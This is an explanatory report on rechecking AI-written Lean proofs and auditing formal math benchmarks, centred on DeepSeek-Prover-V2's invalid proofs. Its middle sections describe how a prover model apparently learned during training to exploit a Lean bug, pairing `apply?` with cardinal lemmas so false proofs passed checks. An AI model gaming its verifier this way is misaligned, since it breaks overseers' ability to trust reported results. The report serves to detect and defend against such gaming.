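For a benchmark problem, the trusted statement should come from the benchmark's own repository, at the version the laboratory used, because the problem can differ between versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compare two versions of a 1962 olympiad problem in miniF2F. One assumes that √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) is greater than 1/2. Harmonic's version assumes instead that the square root of that whole difference is greater than 1/2, and it also has a different upper bound for x, so a proof of one version does not prove the other.

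Sometimes a laboratory publishes a proof without a separate statement. The quickest solution is to copy the file and replace the proof with `sorry`, as Zhu suggested for DeepSeek's archive, but the comparison then only tests the laboratory's statement against itself. If a rechecker did this to Rute's example and kept the line that redefines addition, the false-looking theorem would pass. Böving called automatically creating challenge files from untrusted code an easy trap, since Comparator relies on the challenge being trustworthy.

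The copied file is useful if a person then reads it. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) proposes tracing the main theorem and the definitions it uses, putting only those in a template project, and inspecting the template by hand before running the machine checks. The proposal was a response to a proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem by the AI system Gauss. The theorem's statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib, so a person checking the statement could ignore nearly all of the code.

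Reading a definition may not be enough to tell whether it is right. Rute suggested following the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier formalization project, by proving theorems that characterize each definition, much as programmers write tests. For `TwinPrime`, one could prove that 3 and 5 qualify and 7 does not. The shortened definition would fail the test for 7 because it accepts 7 as a prime without requiring 9 to be prime too.

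A better option for a short theorem is to write the statement again without looking at the laboratory's version, then prove the new statement from the laboratory's theorem. Rute suggested this too. It takes longer, but two people working separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

### Errors in the trusted statement

Comparing the proved theorem with the trusted statement cannot establish that the trusted statement is right. CombiBench once contained an olympiad problem about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. To say that N was minimal, the Lean statement assumed that no smaller number was a period. But in Lean, 0 counts as a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The assumption was therefore impossible to satisfy. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish the problem without considering any words, and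 its proof would pass every check described so far. The benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

Arithmetic is another common source of errors. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 4 − 24 is 0. One problem is to find when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, for t between 1 and 6. The right answer is t = 2, but with natural numbers Lean calculates (4 − 24) + 180 = 180, so the statement is false. Lean also defines division by zero as 0.

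Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such errors in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns and then try to prove them harmless. For a division, the program tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and reports a finding if it can't. The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in total.

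Most of those findings are warnings, not confirmed errors, including 1,518 about division and 796 about natural-number subtraction. When the team labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 were real and 13 were false alarms. The total also includes duplicates, because many of the versions overlap. Two releases of miniF2F contain the same statements divided into different sets, so the same 74 findings are counted twice.

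A smaller group of 398 findings have machine-checked proof that something is wrong (the paper gives 399 in one sentence). ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark, accounts for 208 of them. The programs flagged 199 axioms there, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. They also found 79 counterexamples across the benchmarks, each a set of values that makes a supposed theorem false.

The certified errors are only a minimum. The programs certified five in the original ProofNet, but *Ground False*, another audit, combined Lean checks with an AI judge and human review and found that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements were false. Another 100 were not false but did not match the original problem. The same method gave error rates from 4.8% to 60% in six other benchmarks, so they depend heavily on how carefully the developers prepared the benchmark.

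Errors in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified errors and tested two provers before and after correcting them. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were impossible to prove. After correction, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model solved three and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and the provers' success rates fell when the team repaired such statements in ProofNet. Because the first test used only 20 problems, all chosen for their errors, it does not show how much errors lower scores across a whole benchmark.

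Rechecking released proofs will mostly turn up errors in the formal statements that made the prover's task easier. If an error makes a statement impossible to prove, there is no valid proof to release, whereas a statement that is too easy is especially likely to be proved and released. The two PutnamBench problems that Tsoukalas removed from DeepSeek's count were too easy as stated. Rechecking can therefore show some of the ways a benchmark overrates a prover, but not how much it underrates one.

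Careful human review helps, but it misses some errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 research theorems that people formalized and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. In seven other cases, they found that the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team confirmed the findings and fixed the statements before release. Older models were much less reliable. In tests by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of known errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real.

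A rechecker can also test a formal statement by trying to prove things from it. A quick proof that the hypotheses contradict each other, or that the statement is false, shows that the formalization is faulty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, inserted both right and wrong answers into its solved yes-or-no problems and ran automatic proof attempts on the resulting statements. None succeeded, which is reassuring because an easy proof of a hard problem usually means the statement is wrong. The team also confirmed that the formal statements of 50 solved problems were provable. These tests cannot detect every error, so someone still has to compare the statement with the original problem.

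### Statements that already contain the answer

Many olympiad problems ask contestants to find something, such as all real numbers with a certain property, but a Lean theorem has to state the answer. If a person fills it in beforehand, the prover has an easier task than the contestants did. Lean users call this easy mode, and they call it hard mode when the system must also find the answer.

All three problems that AlphaProof solved in 2024 were of this type. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), Heather Macbeth asked whether the system had found the answers itself or been given them. Buzzard replied that it was hard mode, and that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds". Wieser confirmed that the input left the answer blank, with some safeguards against filling the blank in a way that changed the type of the equation.

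Google DeepMind's solutions page also says that people translated the problems into Lean and that the agent generated and formalized the answers. Rute recalled in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) that Google DeepMind asked its language model Gemini for possible answers, translated them into Lean, and had AlphaProof try to prove or disprove each one. Rute also recalled that wrong answers were usually quick to disprove.

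Harmonic said only that a separate system, which it did not describe, had supplied the answers for Aristotle in 2025. Both companies say that AI found the answers, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But the finished Lean files look the same whether a model or a person filled in the answer, so rechecking them cannot confirm either company's account.

To make the 2025 results easier to compare, Myers published Lean statements of that year's problems on July 16. They included all five non-geometry problems, each of which requires finding an answer. Harmonic used its own statements, although Myers argued that companies reporting Lean results should use the published ones or agree on another common set. Myers said companies that did neither would deserve criticism for "evading comparability".

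This is a fair criticism of claims about performance. Ralph Furman wondered whether Problem 1 would be easier with natural numbers than with points in the plane, and nobody can answer such questions if every company writes its own version. Separate statements are less of an obstacle to checking validity, because an outsider can take Myers's version, insert Harmonic's answer, and try to derive the resulting statement from Harmonic's theorem.

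Leaving the answer blank creates another difficulty, because a prover may fill it by restating the question. Asked for all numbers with some property, it can answer "the set of all numbers with that property" and prove the theorem in one step. Comparator allows blanks if the configuration file lists them under `definition_names`, and it checks that each has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms. Reservoir warns that this does not prevent such answers and calls for an additional check, possibly by a person. Axiom Math likewise does not try to judge what counts as a proper answer. The simplest procedure is for a person to read the proposed answer, write it into the trusted file if it is acceptable, and then run the comparison with no blanks.

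Most benchmark scores avoid this problem because they come from easy mode, in which the theorem includes the answer. Oktai Tatanov noted in July 2025 that miniF2F and PutnamBench normally work this way, and that PutnamBench's leaderboard for systems that had to find the answer themselves was empty. CombiBench also tests provers without the answer, and the Kimina team trained its later prover to fill in blanks. The two modes measure different abilities, so a reader comparing scores needs to know which mode each laboratory used.

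## The invalid proofs released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Three of the proofs released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are invalid. Two are Putnam solutions in the paper's appendix, and the third was among the validation problems in the miniF2F archive. Lean users found all three within about a day of the model's release on April 30, 2025, and spent the next few days working out how the proofs had passed DeepSeek's own check. This is the best documented case of released AI proofs failing a recheck.

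### Proofs that skip the hard step

Wang Jingting had tried the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, and liked it. But in the forum thread that Jiang started, Wang found it odd that both Putnam proofs in the paper used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. Neither proof seemed to prove anything else of substance.

One of them is for problem A4 of the 2005 competition. The problem takes an n-by-n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal to one another. If a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, the contestant has to show that ab ≤ n. The core of the model's proof, slightly simplified, is:

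```
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
  _ = n := by simp
```

`Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal number, the size of a possibly infinite set, into a natural number. Here it doesn't change the values, so the middle line restates the whole problem, and the model left that line to `apply?`. Jason Rute noticed that the proof doesn't use most of the assumptions, including the assumption that the rows are orthogonal. The claim is false without that assumption. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix of 1s has a = b = 2, so ab = 4, which is greater than 2.

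The other printed proof, for problem B4 of 2007, is also invalid. The problem is to find the number of pairs of polynomials that satisfy a certain equation. Mantas Baksys noticed that the proof includes variations of the answer as unproved intermediate claims and uses the last one to finish.

The miniF2F problem `algebra_amgm_prod1toneq1_sum1tongeqn` is to show that if n nonnegative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The model first tried to prove the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality and left the main step to the search tactic `apply?`. No search could have found a proof, because the model had written the inequality incorrectly and the resulting statement was false. The statement raises the product of m numbers to the power 1/m, but m is a natural number, and Lean rounds such a division down. For m = 2 the power is 0, so the inequality would require any two nonnegative numbers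 to have an average of at least 1.

On May 1 Auguste Poiroux ran all of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.9.0, the correct version, and reported no problems. Five minutes later Pietro Monticone pointed to the validation file that used `apply?`. Poiroux's run was careful and independent, but it checked each proof by the messages Lean printed, as DeepSeek's checker did, and Lean had printed nothing to suggest that this proof was incomplete.

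### Why Lean printed no error

The participants first suspected the tools around Lean. Poiroux thought the REPL was losing a warning. Thomas Zhu suspected a limit on the number of messages, because `apply?` can print hundreds of lines of suggestions and VS Code stops at 500 messages. On May 2, Zhu ran DeepSeek's files in a new Lean 4.9.0 project without the REPL. The warning was still missing, so the fault was in Lean.

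If `apply?` finds a lemma that finishes the goal, it uses it. Otherwise, it prints partial suggestions and closes the goal with `sorry`. Eric Wieser explained that this spares people an "unsolved goals" error while they are still working on a proof. This is normally harmless because Lean warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. Monticone confirmed that Lean 4.9.0 gives this warning for a one-line proof of `False` by `apply?`.

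The warning disappears if the proof also contains a certain kind of error. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a few lines:

```
import Mathlib.Tactic.TypeStar

theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

The second line of the theorem refers to a type in an unspecified universe, or level of types. The statement of `f` has no matching universe, so Lean should stop with an error. The third line is an ordinary failed search. In Lean 4.9.0, Zhu saw neither the universe error nor the warning about `sorry`. Zhu also added a false theorem of this kind to a GitHub project, and the project's automatic build passed.

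After reporting an error, Lean normally inserts an internal version of `sorry`, called a synthetic sorry, so that it can continue with the file. It then hides later errors that involve this placeholder, since they are usually consequences of the first one. In the affected versions, `apply?` inserted a synthetic sorry without reporting any error, so Lean hid the universe error.

The universe error also stopped elaboration early. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that Lean stops before it adds the theorem to the environment, so it never reaches the `sorry` warning. The build then finishes successfully, without the theorem. Lean never sent the proof to the kernel, so this was not a kernel error.

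In the two Putnam proofs, the universe error came from the cardinal numbers. RexWang reproduced it with a short "proof" that any natural number k is at most any other natural number n, using `Cardinal.toNat` and `apply?`. Replacing `apply?` with an ordinary `sorry` made the hidden error appear. This also explains why the 2005 proof would not compile with `sorry` in place of `apply?`, which Monticone had noticed and found puzzling.

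Zhu argued that `apply?` should not close a goal it has failed to prove. Patrick Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, but Zhu thought the change would help both. The behavior had confused human users before.

### What each check reported

The table shows how the invalid miniF2F proof fared in each check on Lean 4.9.0.

| Check | Result | Did it catch the fault? |
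|---|---|---|
| Build with `lake build` | Succeeds | No |
| Scan for a `sorry` warning | Finds search suggestions and notes about unused tactics, but no `sorry` warning | No |
| lean4checker | Reports no error | No |
| `#print axioms` | Reports an unknown constant | Yes |
| Rob Lewis's autograder | Reports "Declaration not found in submission" | Yes |
| SafeVerify | Reports that the theorem is not in the submission | Yes |

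The three successful checks all look for the theorem by name, which lean4checker does not do.

On May 5, Rute (2025) recommended in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that DeepSeek build its proofs, list their axioms, replay them, and compare them with reference statements. Rute noted that listing the axioms exposes the invalid proof because Lean returns an error that the theorem doesn't exist, not because `sorryAx` appears in the list as one would expect. A script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would therefore pass the invalid proof.

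Comparator should reject a file in which a listed theorem is missing, because it has to find each listed theorem in the compiled solution before it can compare the statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in suggesting that Comparator does not deal with this fault.

A plain text search for `apply?` is also useful. Deming Xu ran one on DeepSeek's miniF2F archive and found the tactic in only one file. Using `apply?` doesn't by itself make a proof invalid, because the tactic sometimes finds a lemma that works. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on software for proof search, therefore overstates slightly when it equates `apply?` with `sorry`. But banning the tactic by default, as *LeanTree* does, is sensible because a finished proof can name the lemma that `apply?` found.

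### How far the scores fell

The invalid proofs had little effect on DeepSeek's main scores. RexWang's axiom check and GasStationManager's run of SafeVerify both rejected only the one miniF2F proof. All 217 test proofs passed, so the headline score of 88.9% is unchanged. The validation count fell from 222 to 221 of 244, or from 91.0% to 90.6%.

The two invalid Putnam proofs in the paper are unrelated to the later drop of two in DeepSeek's PutnamBench total. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote those proofs. The score of 49 belonged to the 671-billion-parameter model, and all 49 of its proofs passed SafeVerify when George Tsoukalas checked them.

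The total fell only because two of the benchmark statements were too easy. Tsoukalas sent DeepSeek corrected versions, and the score became 47 of 657. He still called the model a "step change improvement." Other developers adopted the lower number, and the abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2* gives 47 as the record its model surpassed.

During the five weeks before Tsoukalas reported, people outside DeepSeek had only the two bad examples to judge by. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the AI benchmarking and research organization Epoch AI, told InfoQ (2025) that the forum discussion "suggests the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense." This was a fair description of the two public proofs but wrong about the 49 that DeepSeek had sent privately.

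Ren and colleagues reported in the original paper that the smaller model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning," they attributed this to its frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, and printed the two Putnam proofs as examples. Both are invalid. The other proofs are not public, so nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many of the 13 are valid, and the total of 62 should be disregarded.

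The paper's own results contained a clue. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write a proof directly or reason in ordinary language first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the scores on PutnamBench were:

| Model | Writes the proof directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

On PutnamBench, the smaller model did worse when it reasoned first, and it beat the larger model when both wrote proofs directly. Both results were the opposite on each of the other four benchmarks in the paper. Such a strange result is a good reason to read the proofs. *LeanTree* suggests that the smaller model did better on some problems about cardinals because it had learned to exploit `apply?`.

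### Whether the model learned to exploit the fault

Rute wrote on May 1 that the miniF2F proof probably came from an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. Massot asked for more restraint and pointed out that the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which never checked that the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute apologized later that day for being too sensationalist.

Zhu, by contrast, at first attributed much of the odd behavior to coincidence and doubted that `Cardinal.toNat` had anything to do with it. After reproducing the fault the next morning, Zhu took back much of this and now thought the smaller model really had discovered and exploited the fault. It had used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue," and the function turned out to be exactly what was needed to hide the failed search.

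Rute had reasonably objected to this view, asking why a model that had found a way to prove anything did not use it everywhere. Leni Aniva suggested that training had not gone on long enough. Another possible reason is that the trick works only in combination with a universe error. On Lean 4.9.0, a failed `apply?` normally produces a warning, so DeepSeek's checker would have rejected the proof. Most school problems give a model no reason to mention cardinals, though it would be more likely to do so in a problem about the size of a finite set.

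DeepSeek's training method could easily have made this exploit more common. Ren and colleagues describe adding proofs that Lean accepted to the training data for the next version of the model. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards based on whether Lean accepted each proof. Either stage would have reinforced a false proof that Lean accepted. It's therefore reasonable to say that the smaller model learned to exploit the fault, if this means only that training made a successful pattern more common. Nothing in the public record shows that the model represented the proofs as false.

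DeepSeek eventually accepted most of this. It revised the paper in the summer of 2025, and Rute and GasStationManager described the changes on the forum in August. In the new version, DeepSeek acknowledges that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It also gives an example of the model exploiting contradictory assumptions in CombiBench's problem about an infinite periodic word. That contradiction is an error in the problem statement, unrelated to `apply?`. According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek also maintains in the revised paper that the larger model's outputs do not exploit the bug.

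GasStationManager doubted this last claim. DeepSeek had removed the invalid miniF2F proof from its archive and lowered one entry in a table of validation results from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. According to its title, the table lists results for the larger model, which suggests that this model wrote the invalid proof.

The original paper makes this less certain. According to the note under the table, DeepSeek collected the validation proofs throughout an earlier training process and then ran the larger model on the remaining problems. The earlier process solved 220 of the 244 problems, including all 18 in the category that later lost one. The larger model solved two more, both in a different category. Elsewhere, the paper attributes a validation score of 90.2%, or 220 of 244, to a system that combined the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 with a specialized 7-billion-parameter prover.

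A small prover may well have written the invalid file, in which case the revised paper could be right about the larger model. DeepSeek should be able to tell from its records which model wrote the file, but none of the current authors joined the discussion. Huajian Xin took part, but had left before colleagues finished the project. Even if the larger model wrote the file, one bad file among 439 would not show that it regularly exploited the fault.

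### New proofs from the same model in 2026

The smaller model is public, so other researchers can look for the same behavior in new proofs. Vamshi and Yang did so in August 2026 while testing a new search method in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. Plain sampling generates several separate proofs of each problem. Their tree search proposes intermediate steps and makes more attempts on branches that look promising, partly because proofs there have compiled.

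Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`. The table gives the DeepSeek model's results on the 659 PutnamBench problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
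| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The 7-billion-parameter model solved 25 problems. Without the audit, it would have appeared to solve 44, close to the 47 that made the much larger version the record holder in 2025.

Tree search produced more false proofs than plain sampling, but it also found more valid ones. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of tree search's solutions and 44% of plain sampling's. These similar shares support Vamshi and Yang, who do not blame the search method for the false proofs. The search could still play some part, because a branch in which false proofs compile earns a higher reward and the search returns to it. Vamshi and Yang ran PutnamBench only once for each setting, so small differences mean little.

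The same audit found no dependence on `sorryAx` in the successful proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model or a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. The evidence is stronger for Goedel than for Kimina because all of DeepSeek's false proofs were on PutnamBench, and Vamshi and Yang report PutnamBench scores only for DeepSeek and Goedel, although they write that they audited every model on every benchmark.

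Even the DeepSeek model had no false proofs among its successes on miniF2F or two physics benchmarks, although it sometimes tried the same pattern of combining `apply?` with lemmas about cardinals. On PutnamBench, a substantial number of its successful proofs again used this pattern. Because the pattern has persisted in new outputs, the two printed proofs are hard to dismiss as a fluke.

### Which versions of Lean have the fault

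In 2025, Zhu and RexWang both concluded that the fault affects Lean 4.12.0 and earlier. Vamshi and Yang's use of Lean 4.15.0 seems at first to contradict this. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, the fault affects every version before 4.20.0, which includes 4.15.0.

The results from 2025 and 2026 are compatible because the proofs failed in different ways on different Lean versions. The theorem was missing on Lean 4.9.0, whereas on Lean 4.15.0 it exists but depends on `sorryAx`. Kim Morrison had already shown this difference in May 2025 by demonstrating the autograder on both versions. It could not find the declaration on 4.9.0 and reported "Proof contains sorry" on 4.15.0. Vamshi and Yang tend to treat the two cases as one. They describe the original fault as producing declarations that depend on `sorryAx`, but on Lean 4.9.0 there was no declaration.

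The most likely reason the false proofs passed the first check, on Lean 4.15.0, is that the check was too weak. Vamshi and Yang describe it in one place as a scan of the source for `sorry`, a word that doesn't appear in a proof that uses `apply?`. They compiled the proofs with the Kimina Lean Server, which can also report whether a proof uses `sorry`. In May 2025 Marco Dos Santos ran one of the printed Putnam proofs through that server, and it correctly reported that the proof was incomplete. If Vamshi and Yang had relied on the server's reports, they should have caught at least some of the false proofs before the audit. The paper does not include Lean's messages for these proofs, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

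DeepSeek's original paper reports that the smaller model, when it reasons first, solves 9 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts per problem and 10 with 128. Vamshi and Yang were left with the same counts for plain sampling after the audit. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that their first check accepted false proofs that DeepSeek's checker, despite its faults, would have rejected.

The disagreement over 4.12 and 4.20 may also arise because the two versions mark different events. Participants who tested the known examples found that the missing warning had returned well before 4.20.0; Poiroux, for example, saw it for the miniF2F proof on Lean 4.18.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the end of the fault by a change to Lean's code that went into 4.20.0. The main symptom may have disappeared earlier, with this change removing the underlying cause. Anyone who needs to know about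 a particular version can run Zhu's short example on it.

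## What rechecks of the other provers found

No outsider seems to have reported an invalid proof in the files released for Kimina-Prover, Seed-Prover, Aristotle or AlphaProof. People looked for invalid proofs in the Kimina-Prover and Aristotle files and found none. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the Seed-Prover and AlphaProof files are valid, because nobody seems to have posted a full recheck of them.

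| Released files | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2: 438 miniF2F proofs | Axiom audit by Yang and colleagues | All pass with the standard axioms |
| Kimina-Prover Preview: 197 miniF2F proofs | The same audit | 186 pass with the standard axioms; 11 also require trust in the compiler |
| Aristotle: 2025 olympiad project | Build and axiom lists by Martin Dvořák; Kim Morrison read the steps that use the compiler | Everything builds; three proofs require trust in the compiler |
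| Seed-Prover: 2025 olympiad proofs | A version of SafeVerify exists for them | No posted result |
| AlphaProof: nine proofs | Timothy Chow tried one on a newer Lean | Failed because Mathlib had changed |
| Goedel-Prover-V2: miniF2F files | None possible | The files contain no proofs |

### ProofGate's audit of 635 proofs

The largest of these rechecks used ProofGate, a Python package that Yang and colleagues released in 2026. For each proof, it lists the axioms used, searches the source for banned tactics, tries to prove the negation of the statement, and scores how well the formal statement matches the original problem. ProofGate combines the results into one number, called Faithful-Pass, but the separate results are more useful because an axiom list is far more reliable than a matching score.

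Yang and colleagues ran the axiom check with the Mathlib version that each prover needs. All 635 proofs passed when the check allowed the compiler axioms as well as the three standard ones, and none depended on `sorry`. With only the standard axioms, all 438 DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 of Kimina's 197 failed because they use `native_decide`. Without those 11, Kimina's miniF2F score would fall from 80.7% to 76.2%, or 186 of 244.

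The perfect result for DeepSeek is almost certainly for its corrected archive, since the original had 439 files, one of them invalid. The result therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek's own checks worked, but it matches the two earlier outside checks of the original archive, which also accepted 438 proofs.

ProofGate's four checks do not include a replay or an exact comparison with a trusted statement. The earlier SafeVerify run covered the replay for DeepSeek. SafeVerify also has a version suitable for Kimina, but nobody seems to have posted results from it. Running it would not take long, since SafeVerify processed DeepSeek's larger archive overnight.

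### Earlier checks of Kimina's files

On the day the Kimina team announced its model, Eric Wieser asked for a list of the miniF2F problems it had solved, and the team released the proofs two days later. Auguste Poiroux read through the proofs and was impressed by their length. Kevin Buzzard had expected five-line proofs and found one of more than 100 lines (discussion in Baksys 2025, *Kimina Prover Preview*).

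A week later, Buzzard noticed that the team's public demo had marked a wrong calculation about the last digits of 5¹⁰⁰ as proved. Jason Rute asked whether the same checker had produced the benchmark score. Bolton Bailey, a member of the team who had not worked on the benchmarking, compiled the released files and found no errors. Jia Li, one of the developers, then traced the fault to the demo's server, which reported a proof as valid if the check timed out. Li added that this should not affect the score, which came from the REPL running on Lean 4.15.

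Bailey's check was useful, but it came from inside the team and covered only compilation. ProofGate added an outside audit of the axioms.

*Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* (Bailey, 2025) introduced a newer model in July 2025. SafeVerify's documentation recommends the Lean 4.15.0 version for checking both releases, which suggests that the newer model's miniF2F solutions are also public. ProofGate's audit covered 197 Kimina proofs, which matches the preview's score exactly, so it probably did not include the newer model's solutions. No other recheck of those solutions seems to be public.

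### What the 15.2% misalignment rate means

ProofGate's matching score flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from the miniF2F test set as misaligned, which would be 33 of the 217 proofs, but the flagged statements are not necessarily wrong.

The score relies on Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

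similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value near 1 means the texts are similar. A statement counts as misaligned if its value falls below a chosen cutoff, so the measured rate of misalignment depends on that cutoff.

A small change in a formal statement can matter a great deal mathematically but barely affect this score. For example, in a problem from the 1983 AIME, an American school competition, x, y and z are numbers greater than 1 and w is a positive number, with log_x w = 24, log_y w = 40 and log_xyz w = 12. The contestant has to find log_z w, which is 60. In the Lean statement that Kimina proved, all four variables are natural numbers. Buzzard noticed something odd because the statement also assumes that w is at least 0, which is true of every natural number.

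Kimina's proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't cover fractions or irrational numbers because it is stated for ℕ instead of ℝ. The narrower statement is hardly any easier here, because the same algebra works for real numbers. But a program that compares the general meaning of two texts could easily miss a one-symbol difference. It could also flag a correct statement just because Lean code looks different from English.

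Yang and colleagues note that their rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in a separate project, ReForm. That is mildly reassuring about the total, but it doesn't show that the program and the experts would flag the same problems. If each flagged 33 statements with no overlap, the rates would match exactly, but all the program's flags would be wrong.

An axiom audit gives a definite result for each proof, and anyone who repeats it should get the same result. The matching score is better for choosing which statements a person should read first.

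There is stronger evidence that a few of the statements are wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checking programs on the Kimina team's version of the test set, which DeepSeek also used with a few corrections. The programs reported 37 possible problems and produced a machine-checked proof of an error for one of them. Separately, Thomas Zhu found in May 2025 that the statement of `mathd_algebra_275` was wrong and that DeepSeek's proof plainly relied on the error. Kimina-Prover had not solved that problem. All 217 of DeepSeek's test proofs are valid in Lean, but because of this error at least one does not solve the intended school problem.

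### Aristotle's olympiad proofs

Harmonic's announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, describes every solution as "formally verified down to foundational axioms." Dvořák's axiom lists showed that this was not quite true of the released files, because the three proofs that use `native_decide` also depended on a compiler axiom.

Morrison reviewed these steps the same morning and thought they were correct. In the discussion that Meiburg started, Morrison was still uneasy about two of them because running the calculations separately made Lean panic, meaning that it reported an error and continued with a default value. This was partly because Harmonic's statement of problem 4 picks an item from a list with the notation `[i]!`, which returns a default value if the list is too short. Lean's logic uses the same default, so the result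 can still be correct, but it is better for an olympiad proof not to depend on the error being harmless. Joseph Myers had avoided the notation in a separate formalization of the problem.

Meiburg, a co-author of the Aristotle paper, counted 16 uses of `native_decide` in the three proofs. Most prove small facts, such as that 2 divides 8 exactly three times or that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. The claim about the set is easy to prove in ordinary Lean. The other 15 use library functions defined by a form of recursion the kernel cannot evaluate, so switching to `decide +kernel` would not work.

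Participants disagreed about how much this mattered. Myers argued that a proof that needs human review is an informal solution, even if it is written in Lean. Niels Voss would normally treat the compiler axiom like `sorryAx` when checking an untrusted proof, but was willing to accept these proofs if a trivial edit could remove the axiom. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, defended `native_decide` as a powerful tactic that rarely caused errors, but said Harmonic could turn it off with little loss of performance.

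That December, *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025) proposed a way to settle such cases. If somebody can prove the same step without `native_decide`, the original use was harmless. GasStationManager wrote instructions for the AI coding tool Claude Code to find these replacement proofs, and tested the instructions on Aristotle's olympiad solutions and a few of Kimina's miniF2F proofs. All the attempts eventually succeeded.

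This is good evidence that Aristotle's three proofs were sound, and it suggests that Kimina's remaining `native_decide` proofs are too. Henrik Böving pointed out that the method will not work for very large calculations, where a record of every step could take up gigabytes. GasStationManager agreed, but noted that AI provers tend to use `native_decide` for small cases.

The statements of Aristotle's theorems have had less scrutiny than the proofs. Harmonic's separate statement files do not match its solutions, so a rechecker cannot simply use them as the trusted copy. Myers had published independent statements of the five non-geometry problems, but nobody seems to have posted a proof that Harmonic's theorems imply them.

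### A weaker version of an Erdős problem

Aristotle's later work on open problems includes a valid proof that achieved less than it seemed to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 on its own, but that the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Replay and an axiom audit could not have revealed this mismatch.

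Boris Alexeev found similar errors while using ChatGPT to explain known solutions to Erdős problems and Aristotle to formalize them. The statement of problem 56 lacked some hypotheses, and the statement of problem 480 required m rather than n to be nonzero. His project formalized about ten solutions with little human help, so these errors were not especially rare.

Proofs like these are not always strictly checked before publication. In late December 2025, Rute asked several people working on AI proofs whether they used Comparator. The group included the maintainer of PutnamBench, two people solving Erdős problems with AI, and a member of the Seed-Prover team. By early January, none had said yes. Alexeev replied that every proof was checked before upload, either by hand or with a homemade script that was "definitely easily exploitable."

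### Seed-Prover, AlphaProof and Goedel-Prover

SafeVerify's documentation gives no results for the version that checks Seed-Prover's published solutions. The author may well have run that version, but its availability doesn't show that a recheck was completed.

Seed-Prover's olympiad solutions did get another kind of outside assessment. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that the olympiad certified a score of 30 points, with full marks on problems 2 to 5 and two points on problem 1. The system finished problem 1 only after a longer search, so the certified score does not cover that complete proof. Only problems 3, 4 and 5 have both full marks and a Lean proof, because ByteDance solved problem 2, the geometry problem, outside Lean.

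The newer Seed-Prover 1.5 is harder to check. In Zheng (2025), *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, Bas Spitters asked where to find the model, and Zheng Yuan replied that it was not open source. Outsiders therefore cannot run it on the same problems, and they can recheck its claimed scores only if they have the original proof files.

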